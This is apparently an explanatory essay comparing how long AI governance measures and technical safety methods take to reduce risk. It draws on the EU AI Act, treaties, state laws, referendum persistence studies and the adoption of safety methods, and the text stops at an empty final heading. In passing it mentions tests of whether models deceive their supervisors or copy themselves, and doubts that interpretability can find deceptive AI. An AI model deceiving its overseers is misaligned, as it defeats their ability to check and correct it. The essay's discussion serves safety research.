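# How the slow payoff of AI governance work affects the choice between it and technical safety work

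## What is a payoff lag, and why does it matter for work on AI risk?

A payoff lag is the time between starting a piece of work and when it begins to reduce risk. The lag matters more for work on AI risk than in most fields because many people in the field expect AI that can drastically change civilisation to arrive at some unknown date. Work that starts to help only after that date may help much less, or not at all.

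In one project, a few lawyers and policy analysts might help a legislator draft a law requiring AI companies to let outsiders test their most capable models before release. (A model is a trained AI system, such as the one behind a chatbot.) In another, a team of engineers might build a safety test for a model that a company plans to release next year. The test would be a set of tasks meant to reveal whether the model will deceive the people supervising it.

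Suppose the drastic kind of AI arrives in three years. The bill may still be in committee, or it may have passed with a grace period still running, and either way it has protected nobody yet. The engineers have had perhaps two or three releases on which to use their test, and if a bad result led the company to hold back or repair a model, they did some good. Now suppose it arrives in fifteen years. The law may have been in force for a decade, with an agency behind it and inspectors who have learnt from their early mistakes. The test is probably obsolete, because the models of that year will differ greatly from the one the engineers had in mind, unless other researchers kept improving it or the inspectors adopted it. (They might well have to. A law that requires testing does little until somebody has invented a test worth running.)

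### The basic terms

The lawyers are doing AI governance work, which covers the laws, institutions, agreements and company rules under which people build and use AI. *AI governance*, a reference entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, describes a range from global coordination on regulation to incentives for companies to be more cautious in their research. The engineers are doing technical safety work, which is research and engineering meant to make AI systems themselves safe, or to test whether they are. Some people do both. *Technical governance*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a field between the two that mainly requires a quantitative background, though being able to explain technical ideas to non-experts often matters more than being at the research frontier.

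*What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser 2019) defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, the large grantmaker where Muehlhauser worked, had used this definition since 2016, but he wrote that most people who encountered it misunderstood it. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord offers more concrete markers. He counts AI as transformative once it could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend), has put half of all people permanently out of work, or has doubled the worldwide pace of technological progress. These could happen years apart. But Ord's definition is more useful here because he chose the threshold with planning in mind, as the point before which people would want most of their plans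 to have paid off.

Arrival is the point at which transformative AI comes into existence, though this will probably happen gradually. Ord compares the approach to advanced AI to hikers climbing into a cloud. No single step takes them inside, but it was still sensible to plan for the cloud from the valley. According to *Not all short timelines are created equal*, many people who worry little about AI catastrophe expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) very soon, but expect it to take a very long time to transform the real world. They can agree with people who are more worried about AI on when the technology will exist, and still disagree on when it will matter.

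Finally, AI timelines are a probability distribution over the date of arrival, showing how likely arrival is in each year. In conversation, people often reduce this to a single year, which Ord thinks is a mistake. Experts' central guesses differ by decades, and a careful forecaster will usually spread their own probability across decades too, so anyone who plans for only one date is ignoring most of what forecasters believe.

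### The stages of a payoff lag

Economists studied policy delays long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, Milton Friedman (1948) divided the delay in a government's response to an economic disturbance into three parts: the time before anyone recognises the need to act, the time from then until the government acts, and the time until the action has an effect. When Okun (1972) appraised the case against active economic policy, he still quoted Friedman's three lags as part of it.

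A payoff lag starts at a different point. Friedman started his clock when the need arose, whereas a payoff lag begins when somebody starts working, so years in which nobody noticed the problem do not count towards it. For a governance measure it helps to cut the remainder more finely, into five stages:

1. Preparing the idea, which ends when there is a proposal precise enough for someone to adopt.
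2. Winning adoption, which ends when a legislature, a group of states or a company commits to it.
3. Entry into force, which ends when the duty actually binds.
4. Compliance, which ends when the people under the duty have changed what they do.
5. Effect on risk, which ends when their changed conduct makes harm less likely.

Public attention tends to focus on adoption, but a measure can get stuck at any of the five stages. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* attributes much of the difficulty to implementation, which includes working out details, bargaining between agencies and drafting language that holds up. The guide says this is often a bigger bottleneck than having good ideas. It also gives an example of failure at the last stage. Congress passed major laws against the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022, in part because the laws mainly addressed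 prescriptions while illegally produced fentanyl drove the increase. A group that considered its work done when the bills passed would have been wrong. American export controls on advanced AI chips had a milder problem. They were in force, but a loophole let companies use controlled chips remotely, and the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close it in January 2026, according to 80,000 Hours.

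Speed at one stage is also a poor guide to speed at the next. Friedman suspected that the policies quickest to adopt were the slowest to work. A central bank can buy or sell bonds almost at once, but the effects reach the wider economy slowly. A government building programme takes a long time to start but then employs people almost immediately. He called much of this reasoning conjectural, and it would be rash to assume the same ordering for AI, but the general point applies well enough. A company might adopt an internal safety rule in a week and take two years to get its engineers to follow it under commercial pressure.

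Technical safety work also has stages, which are easy to miss because a paper or piece of software appears so early. The engineers in the example must first find a set of tasks that seems to measure deception. They must then check that a model which does well on the tasks also behaves honestly elsewhere, and that it has not simply learnt to recognise a test. This work produces knowledge, but the test improves safety only once developers adopt it, which means running it on the models that matter and being willing to delay a release over the result.

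The path from research to use has been studied best in medicine. In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) used eleven dated markers to follow a treatment from the submission of a research proposal to standard practice. The markers in between include the first patient, the main publication, regulatory approval and first routine use. The team tried the scheme on seven treatments for heart disease and mental illness. Their diagram shows overlapping tracks, because laboratory work continues while clinics use an early version, and a treatment can stall and go back for more research. So the total lag need not equal the sum of the stages. Hanney and colleagues also warn against treating every delay as waste, since checking that a treatment is safe and works takes time. The same applies to the time spent validating an AI safety test.

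The length of a payoff lag depends on where measurement starts and stops. In health policy, the often-repeated figure of 17 years for research to reach patients comes from three studies that measured different parts of the process. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) found this in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, a review of 23 papers on such delays. One of the three studies added together results from separate studies of separate phases but ignored the 6-to-13-year range for one phase. Including that range changes the total from 17 years to between 17 and 23. Only one study in the review followed research as far as its use in practice. Similarly, someone who measures a law from first draft to first inspection, but a safety test from first idea to published paper, will find that governance is slower because of the endpoints they chose.

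Payoff lags also aren't fixed. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discusses the same seventeen-year lag and examines how the wait for a vaccine might shrink to seventeen months in an extreme crisis.

### Lag, likelihood and leverage

A funder who turns down the draft law because "timelines are short" might mean one of three things. The funder might think the law will take too long. Or they might accept that it will take, say, seven years, and think AI is very likely to arrive before then. Or they might think that, whatever the odds, effort spent on a world where AI arrives soon does more good than effort spent on a world where it arrives late. People often confuse these claims, though they call for different evidence.

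How long the work takes depends on legislatures, laboratories and companies, and past cases can help us estimate it. The chance that arrival comes first depends on both AI timelines and the lag, and a simple formula can combine the two into a discount on the benefit. Leverage is how much good a given effort does if arrival falls at a particular date, regardless of how likely that date is. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor of Forethought, compares the leverage of different scenarios without weighing their likelihood. In one of its examples, supporting candidates for state or junior national office is worth more if arrival comes in 2035 or 2045 than in 2027, because the candidates can use those posts to reach more influential ones. By contrast, detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques look most valuable if arrival is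 close.

Separating likelihood from the other two clears up some disputes that seem to be about forecasting. Ord notes that people who talk about early arrival often mean only that it could happen and would matter enormously, while more conservative people reply that a later date is more likely. Both can be right, and on Ord's own distribution both are. Someone who thinks late arrival is more likely can consistently spend a career preparing for early arrival, because one more person would make a bigger difference in that case.

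### When a measure comes too late

In medicine, a longer lag reduces the benefit gradually, because a late treatment still helps the patients who get it. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that British research on heart disease had a yearly return from better health of 13 per cent with a ten-year lag, 9 per cent with seventeen years and 6 per cent with twenty-five. With AI, the benefit may disappear all at once, because a law that takes effect after a misaligned system has taken control is worth nothing.

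But arrival need not go that way, and Ord says only that plans that come to fruition afterwards are likely to be "significantly disrupted". How useful a measure would be after arrival depends largely on its purpose. MacAskill and Taylor distinguish work that makes an AI takeover less likely from work that makes the future better if no takeover happens, such as preventing a small group from using AI to seize a state. A safeguard against that kind of coup has to be in place before the coup, which could be some years after arrival. Rules on liability, or on who may command a powerful system, would also still apply. And if AI transforms the real world slowly, legislatures will have more time after arrival to catch up.

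Unfinished research may also keep some value. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* raises the possibility of starting long-term research now and having AI agents complete it in a couple of years. This is only partly reassuring, because somebody must still trust the agents with safety research when their trustworthiness is in question, and because people who expect to hand over their work would set somewhat different priorities from people who expect to finish it.

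A late measure can also do harm. Friedman feared that a stimulus meant for a slump might take effect only after recovery had begun, making economic swings worse. Similarly, a law built around today's models could keep inspectors busy with checks that no longer matter. 80,000 Hours points out that reversing a harmful policy is much harder than correcting a misguided think-tank report.

### Is governance really the slower kind of work?

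Governance work is not always slower to pay off than technical work. The contrast between the law and the test is largely due to the choice of examples. A company's internal rule would pay off sooner than a decade of basic research into how AI systems reason. Ord's list of activities that take years to pay off includes foundational research and doctorates, as well as rising through the ranks in government. Speed also varies widely within governance. 80,000 Hours thinks American states move much more quickly than the federal government.

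At least one prominent organisation has acted on something close to the opposite view. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had worked since about 2003 on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) called it very unlikely that alignment research would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave the same reason, along with a growing (relative) hope for agreements between governments to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. MIRI argued that technical work would come too late unless policy gave it more time. It did not claim that treaties come quickly, and it thought its own policy efforts very unlikely to succeed, though less so than the other plans it knew of. Its decision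 is therefore weaker evidence about speed than it first appears.

Within MIRI, Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote to the update. She expected more from technical research aimed at regulators and at decision-makers in AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulatory success within one to three years. A reader who replied to the update doubted its pessimism about research, arguing that conceptual progress is often invisible until it arrives suddenly, as with Einstein or Darwin. If so, the lag of basic research is hard for either side to estimate, and a long period without results is weak evidence of how much longer the lag will last.

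The claim that governance work pays off more slowly than technical work is therefore a hypothesis. A fair test of it has to measure the time from when someone starts either kind of work to when the risk begins to fall.

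## How long do governance measures take to work, and how long do they last?

Most of the recent AI laws took one to seven years to go from first public draft to binding duty. Measures that only one government office had to decide on took far less time. But these figures mean little unless you also know what each measure requires and how easily somebody can undo it.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on it in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024). Almost nothing changed for AI companies that day, because the Act's duties apply in phases. The law firm CMS explains that bans on certain practices became enforceable in February 2025, and rules for general-purpose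 models (the kind behind chatbots) followed in August 2025.

The duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, schools, credit and policing, were due to take effect in August 2026. Weeks before that date, the EU postponed them through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new date is 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). These duties will therefore take effect between six and a half and seven and a half years after the proposal, if the dates don't change again. The last date on the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) is in December 2030.

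CMS attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. The delay therefore came at the compliance stage, after the politicians had finished. Companies could not easily follow a general duty until someone had worked out in detail what would satisfy it, and some of that work is technical.

For anyone mainly worried about catastrophic risk, seven years is too long an estimate. The rules that bear most directly on the largest models are those on general-purpose AI, which include duties to manage "systemic risk". The Omnibus didn't delay these rules, and they took effect four years and four months after the 2021 proposal. Even that overstates the time they needed, because legislators only added the chapter on such models during the negotiations. These rules went from first drafts to binding duties in roughly three years.

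The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, about eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025, whereas agreeing on the original Act had taken 32 months. It added prohibitions, effective from 2 December 2026, on AI systems designed to produce realistic intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. It also gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, stronger powers to inspect companies, demand information and impose daily penalties. Once a statute exists, legislators can add to it much faster than they could pass it, and can remove parts of it faster too.

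### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its convention on AI will be the first binding international treaty on the subject once it enters into force. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), the organisation's ministers made AI a priority in July 2019 and set up a committee that September to study whether a treaty was feasible. The committee published a feasibility study in December 2020, ran a consultation in spring 2021, and listed possible elements of a treaty in December 2021. A second committee then took over to negotiate the treaty.

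Hard bargaining took up only about one of the four and a half years between the first committee and the final text. The rest was spent on studies, consultation and waiting for the AI Act. European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks during 2022, because the Act was at a critical stage and they had no mandate from the member states until November. Serious negotiation started in spring 2023 and produced the final text in March 2024.

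The convention opened for signature in September 2024, but it cannot enter into force until five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). That is the only ratification listed among 21 signatories in the Dutch government's treaty database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, all three required member ratifications are still missing, and the convention is not in force more than seven years after work on it began.

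The slow negotiations did not produce a strong treaty. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and the UK, would accept binding rules only for public uses of AI. The final text lets each state choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or take other measures. European governments insisted on leaving out national security. The treaty also excludes research and development, the Council of Europe explains, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Hoxtell reports that companies largely kept quiet during the talks, having realised early on that the result would cost them little. The EU, the only party to have ratified the treaty, can meet its obligations by complying with its existing AI Act.

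### How long other treaties took

The convention has been open for signature for just over two years, which is not an unusually long wait for a treaty to enter into force. Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit that works on intellectual property, listed when 50 international agreements were concluded and when they entered into force. For the 29 agreements on intellectual property, the average gap was 4.1 years and the median 3.6. For the other 21, which cover subjects from climate change to children's rights, the average was 3.4 years and the median 1.9.

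At least two of those dates are misprints. The list has the convention banning anti-personnel landmines entering into force in March 2009, when it did so in March 1999, and it puts the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime about six months too early. Correcting both brings the second group's average down to about 2.9 years and barely moves the median. (The cybercrime convention is perhaps the closest precedent for the AI one. It came from the same organisation, also needed five ratifications, and took about two and a half years to get them.)

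These figures measure only the last part of a treaty's lag because they leave out negotiation. For the AI convention, everything before signature took five years. A funder deciding whether to support work on a new treaty needs to know the full lag.

Two arms control treaties have better-documented beginnings. The Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons from orbit, entered into force in October 1967, less than ten months after the UN General Assembly endorsed the text. But the Assembly had already adopted many of the treaty's principles in a non-binding declaration in December 1963, so the whole process took nearly four years. It helped that the treaty mainly required the superpowers to forgo something neither had yet done. By contrast, the landmine convention required armies to destroy weapons they already owned. Campaigners founded an international coalition for a ban in October 1992,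 states agreed on a text in September 1997, and the convention entered into force eighteen months later. Each party then had four years to destroy its stockpiles, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

A treaty to restrain the most advanced AI development would be more like the landmine case because it would require companies and states to give up something they have and value. It might also need fewer parties. If only a handful of countries can build the most advanced systems, ratification could be quick, and most of the difficulty would be in getting those countries to agree.

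### American states and federal agencies

American state legislatures have moved faster than any of these. In California, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, was introduced in March 2025 and signed that December, and it takes effect in January 2027.

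California's SB 53 took one year partly because a stricter bill had already failed. Wiener introduced that bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. SB 53 left out its requirement for outside audits. Illinois has taken up the idea in SB 315, but the audits start only in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Someone who began working in early 2024 to make audits of AI developers mandatory under American law will have waited about four years for the first one.

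Federal law can be much slower, because Congress often leaves the details to an agency, which must publish a draft rule, take comments and defend the final version in court. *Multiple Challenges Lengthen OSHA's Standard Setting* (US Government Accountability Office, 2012) found that 58 standards issued by the federal workplace safety agency between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. Workplace safety is a notoriously slow area of American regulation, so the average is probably closer to a bad case than a typical one, but a federal AI statute that relied on new rules would face the same procedure.

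The table puts the main cases together.

| Measure | Visible start | Adoption | Duty binds | Start to duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | December 2023 (political agreement) | August 2025 | 4 years 4 months |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2023 (political agreement) | December 2027 | 6 years 8 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems in products | April 2021 | December 2023 (political agreement) | August 2028 | 7 years 4 months |
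| Council of Europe AI convention | September 2019 | May 2024 | Not yet | Over 7 years so far |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| Outer Space Treaty | December 1963 | December 1966 | October 1967 | 3 years 10 months |
| Landmine convention | October 1992 | September 1997 | March 1999 | 6 years 5 months |

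The starting points are not strictly comparable. A bill or a committee is usually the first public sign of an idea that some people had already worked on for a while, so most of these figures leave out part of the preparation. The table also stops when a duty becomes binding, before anyone knows whether it reduces risk. But companies sometimes change their conduct in anticipation of a deadline.

### Is speed bought with weak commitments?

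Some measures take effect almost at once. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department published controls on the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and the main provisions took effect within two weeks. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and days later the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which the companies are to have internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

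Most of these measures are obviously weak. The accord creates no legal duty. The British institute could test a company's unreleased model only if the company let it. The executive order applied largely to federal agencies, as Hoxtell notes, because the administration lacked the authority to impose much on private companies without Congress. The same limit weakened the Council of Europe treaty, since American negotiators would not agree to more than the administration could do at home.

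But the chip controls were both fast and strong. They cut some of the world's most valuable companies off from a large part of their market. The Commerce Department could impose them in days because Congress had given it the power in a 2018 statute, so the slow part was already done. The AI Act's general-purpose rules also benefited from a bill that was already moving through the EU's institutions. The Council of Europe's treaty, by contrast, was both slow and weak.

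Who has to agree to a measure better explains both its speed and its strength. A president acting within existing powers needs nobody's consent, so he can act quickly, and forcefully if those powers are broad. A company can adopt any rule it likes. A treaty open to dozens of countries needs the consent of many governments, and getting it takes years and weakens the text.

The same reasoning suggests that one person can revoke a measure that one person can adopt, and this has happened. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledged in September 2023 to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer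 pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pledge to pause is most valuable when rivals are close, so this exception removes much of its value.

Still, some quick measures have lasted. Both safety institutes survived a change in political mood, though under new names with less emphasis on "safety". They employ staff and do work that is useful to other parts of government. They may have lasted partly because companies did not find them very burdensome. The voluntary accord is only days old, so there is no evidence yet on how long it will last.

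### Can national policy matter if AGI comes by 2030?

In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, some people in the AI safety community argued that national policy was unlikely to do much good if artificial general intelligence arrived before 2030. They said advocates would have to shift public opinion before politicians would act, and that this could take more than seven years. They thought it made more sense to work with the few companies likely to build the technology.

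On timing alone, the argument has held up badly. Someone who started in early 2023 could have worked on the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, on the California or New York laws, or on the design of a safety institute. All of these will have taken effect years before 2030, and they came about without a mass shift in public opinion.

However, the argument was about strong measures, such as forcing developers to isolate their most capable models from outside networks during training, and it has held up better for those. The laws now in force mostly require developers to publish their plans, test their models, manage the risks they find and report incidents. These duties may make an accident less likely, and they give governments information they might later act on. None of them requires a company to stop training a dangerous model when stopping would hurt the company most. So the evidence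 contradicts the claim that policy would come too late to have any effect, but policy may still come too late to do enough.

For somebody starting in October 2026 the arithmetic is tighter, with just over three years left before 2030. A new law on the scale of the AI Act would not make it at the pace of the first. A state bill could, and so could an amendment to a law that already exists, an executive action under existing powers, or work on how regulators apply duties already in force. There is a general point here about lags. The time a whole measure takes is often much longer than the lag on one more person's contribution to it, because that person can join late. An engineer who helps the AI Office decide what counts as an adequate risk assessment might affect a model within months, thanks to people who began in 2021. (Drafts written in advance for a policy window could shorten the wait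 further.)

### Campaigns that never finish

Almost all the figures above come from measures that were eventually adopted. Failed and ongoing campaigns have no adoption date, so averages based on these figures leave them out. Suppose five groups start campaigning for five different laws. Three succeed, after two, four and six years, and the other two are still trying after ten. The average lag among the successes is four years, but the average over all five will be at least 6.4 years, even if both remaining groups win tomorrow, and it has no upper limit if one never wins.

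The treaty list from Knowledge Ecology International marks four agreements as "not in force", so the average time to entry into force leaves out these slow cases. One, a 2005 convention on choice-of-court agreements, entered into force in 2015. Including its ten years raises the corrected average for the non-intellectual-property treaties from about 2.9 years to 3.3. Another, a 2012 treaty on audiovisual performances, took until 2020, and a third, a 1989 treaty on integrated circuits, has still not entered into force. The sample of 58 federal workplace standards has the same defect because it includes only standards the agency finished.

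Statisticians handle unfinished cases by recording each one as a lag of at least the time elapsed so far, then using finished and unfinished cases together to estimate the chance of success by each date. Nobody seems to have assembled the data to do this for AI policy. It would require a list of every serious attempt, including bills that died in committee, which are much harder to find than laws that passed.

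The evidence on AI policy is also biased toward fast successes. Serious efforts to regulate the most advanced models mostly began after 2022, so any that had succeeded by October 2026 must have taken less than four years. Efforts from the same period that need longer haven't succeeded yet. The one-year and two-year lags from California and New York were bound to show up first, so they are not a reliable guide to how long a new campaign will take.

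For planning, a funder would do better to ask how likely the measure is to be in force by 2028, by 2030 and by 2035 than to ask for an average lag. The forecast would also include the chance that the measure never comes into force.

### How long adopted measures last

A long lag is easier to accept if the measure then lasts a long time. The relevant figure is the measure's persistence, meaning the extra time it is in place because its supporters won. If a law would have passed two years later anyway, winning early gained only two years, even if the law stays in force for a century.

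The lasting effect of passing a policy is hard to estimate, because popular policies are both more likely to pass and more likely to survive. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff got around this problem by comparing policies that barely passed with policies that barely failed, a method called a regression discontinuity design. His study, summarised on the EA Forum in *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (zdgroff, 2023), covers more than 800 US state policies put to referendum since 1900, all decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A measure with 50.5 per cent of the vote should be much like one with 49.5 per cent, except that it became law, so later differences between the two groups are probably due to the result.

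Narrowly passing a policy raised the chance that it was in operation 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had narrowly passed were in place, against just under 40 per cent of those that had narrowly failed. Much of the narrowing of this gap happened in the first few decades, when supporters of defeated measures tried again, and the gap then stayed fairly stable. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of the effect at about 50 years, but thinks that passing a policy adds at least 100 years to its life on average, because the gap closes so slowly after the early decades.

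To check whether the surviving policies were just trivial laws nobody bothered to repeal, he rated each policy's importance and used official forecasts of its cost, but neither made a difference. The effect was larger when he left out policies that had arguably become obsolete. His smaller samples of laws passed by Congress and of referendums in other countries showed a similar pattern.

The explanation that best fits his data is that a referendum takes place when interest in a subject is unusually high, and afterwards the subject goes back to being one of thousands that few people think about. He found no sign that policies gain support once in force. Policies that affected more people directly, or received more news coverage before the campaign, persisted somewhat less.

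Charities that estimate the value of policy work usually assume that a success gains about five years. Freitas-Groff argued that this is too low by more than a factor of ten. Vasco Grilo, a commenter on the post, replied that this overstated the error. Such a model assumes that the yearly benefit stays constant for five years. In reality the benefit is likely to shrink in later years, because circumstances change or because another policy would have achieved some of the same effect, and a charity may choose a short period to allow for that. Grilo thought the model should ideally let the benefit decline over time. Freitas-Groff agreed that the number of years and the yearly benefit depend on each other. He was willing to use 50 to 100 years instead of the 150 his results might suggest, but still thought 5 to 10 far too low. Grilo then asked why such a modest correction was enough, and suggested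 measuring what the policies were meant to change, such as the number of hens in cages.

Grilo is right that a law can be in force without doing any good, and the study measures only whether laws are in force. This matters for AI because a reporting requirement written for today's models could stop being useful after five years and still be law after fifty.

Policies that can be adjusted by degrees also seem less persistent than yes-or-no decisions. Freitas-Groff found that proposals defeated in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and he found a similar pattern for taxes. Most AI regulation can be adjusted this way, by changing which models it covers, how often they need testing, or how large the fines are. The EU, for example, kept its high-risk duties but postponed them.

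Defeat is often reversed, according to *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill and Lang, 2023), which used the same method on American local referendums about preserving land. Places where a measure barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums than places where one barely passed, and to pass about 0.28 more. This is consistent with the 40-point gap, since many of Freitas-Groff's narrow losers also passed eventually. But it means that persistence depends on whether anyone is ready to try again. Where supporters would bring a bill back every year, as Wiener did in California, one victory changes less than it would if nobody else were working on the problem.

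### Does any of this carry over to AI?

Biden's order and Anthropic's pledge, described earlier, were both reversed much sooner than a half-life of 50 years would suggest, partly because neither was a law. Freitas-Groff guessed that company policies persist less than laws, though he was very unsure. But he also mentioned a separate paper which found that presidents repeal executive orders even less often than legislatures repeal laws. If that is right, the AI order was an exception, most likely because AI was already a partisan issue. This fits the finding that laws last when people stop thinking about their subject, which few people expect to happen with AI in the next decade.

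Some parts of AI governance may last anyway because they are too dull to attract political attention. Politicians will probably keep fighting over whether governments should slow AI development, but they may never hear of the form companies use to report incidents or the qualifications auditors need. If the referendum evidence applies to AI at all, it applies best to measures like these.

The arrival of transformative AI also limits how much a policy's persistence can be worth. Freitas-Groff himself pointed out that if transformative AI upends everything, a policy may stop mattering long before anyone repeals it. Suppose a law takes effect at the start of 2028. If transformative AI arrives four years later, the chance that the law is still in place is about 95 per cent with a half-life of 50 years and 57 per cent with a half-life of 5. If it arrives after fifteen years, the chances are about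 81 and 13 per cent. So a fragile measure can be nearly good enough if transformative AI arrives early, but durability matters a lot if it arrives late.

We can't learn from referendums since 1900 whether laws will keep working after advanced AI arrives. The persistence of past laws depended on courts that enforced them and legislators who were too busy to revisit them. An AI takeover would end both conditions. In a gentler transition, courts might keep enforcing old laws, but legislators with capable AI assistants might have time to review them far more often. That would make good rules easier to remove, but it would also help get rid of bad ones. Bad policies persist for a long time too, as John Halstead, another commenter on the referendum study, pointed out.

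## Does technical safety work pay off sooner than governance work?

Some technical safety work pays off within months, faster than almost any law. But other technical research has already taken longer than the AI Act or the landmine ban did, and developers still can't rely on it.

The delay before a technical safety method pays off has the same five stages as the delay for a law, with small changes. Entry into force corresponds to the first release on which a developer uses the method, and compliance means that engineers keep using it when it is slow or costly.

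### From first paper to common practice

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI towards goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down. A person watches two short clips of an AI system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the AI system. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI began trying the method on language models in 2019, and in January 2022 it made models trained this way the default for customers building on its technology. ChatGPT came out that November, and within about a year the other big chatbot companies were using human feedback too.

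The method took four years and seven months to go from paper to product, slightly longer than the AI Act's general-purpose rules took to go from proposal to binding duty. It was also easy to adopt because it made models more useful as well as better behaved. A method that only adds cost can't count on being adopted as readily. People in the field still argue about whether this one reduced risk overall, since it also helped turn chatbots into a mass product.

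Tests for dangerous capabilities spread faster. A small team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, began building them in 2022 and tried them on GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The team checked, for instance, whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire money. By May 2024, sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to assess their most advanced models for severe risks. The tests probably spread faster partly because a company can let somebody test a model without changing how it trains one.

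A developer can put its own method to use even faster. In early 2025 Anthropic published a paper on classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' questions and a chatbot's answers for harmful content, such as help with making weapons. By May it was running them on a commercial model. But classifiers have spread slowly to smaller companies. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, complains in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that more than a year after the paper there was still no ready-made version for others to install, so each company's small safety team may have to rebuild it.

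Interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, has taken much longer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tells its history in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Between 2014 and 2020, researchers studied image models and found single neurons that responded to cars or wheels. In 2021 Anthropic turned to language models, where most neurons responded to a jumble of unrelated concepts. This held up progress until researchers found a way to identify combinations of neurons that each stood for one concept. They found more than 30 million of these combinations in one commercial model, which may contain a billion or more.

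In one exercise Amodei describes, a team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams looked for it. More than one found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had used such tools for the first time in its safety tests of a new model.

| Method | Visible start | First use on a commercial model | Common practice | Start to common practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
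| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | January 2022 | 2023 | About 6 years |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 2022 | March 2023 | 2024 | About 2 years |
| Interpretability as a safety check | 2014 | September 2025 | Not yet | Over 12 years so far |

In 2025 Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). Anthropic aims to detect most problems this way by 2027. Others doubt that interpretability will ever be so reliable. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues against the view, which its author once held, that it is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

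These methods all produced results, so the table makes technical work look more successful than it is, just as a list of enacted laws would for governance. A fuller table would include efforts such as MIRI's two decades of alignment research.

### Is the gap between the fields or within them?

Technical safety work can take anywhere from a few weeks to produce results, for a patch to the next model, to well over a decade, for attempts to understand how models work internally. For governance work, the range is from days, for an order under existing powers, to more than seven years, for the Council of Europe's AI convention. Both ranges are far wider than any plausible difference between the two averages, so knowing only that a project is technical is very little help in predicting when it will produce results.

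As with laws, how soon technical work has an effect depends largely on who must agree to it first. A patch for a company's next model needs only that company's consent. Much of the apparent speed of technical work therefore comes from being close to a developer, an advantage shared by governance specialists inside the same company. An outside academic with a promising technical method may wait as long for results as a lobbyist does.

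Technical work gives faster feedback. An engineer can often find out within days whether a method works on today's models, and drop it if it doesn't. People who draft a law may wait years to see whether it changes how companies behave, and by then it is much harder to start again.

### How technical work depreciates

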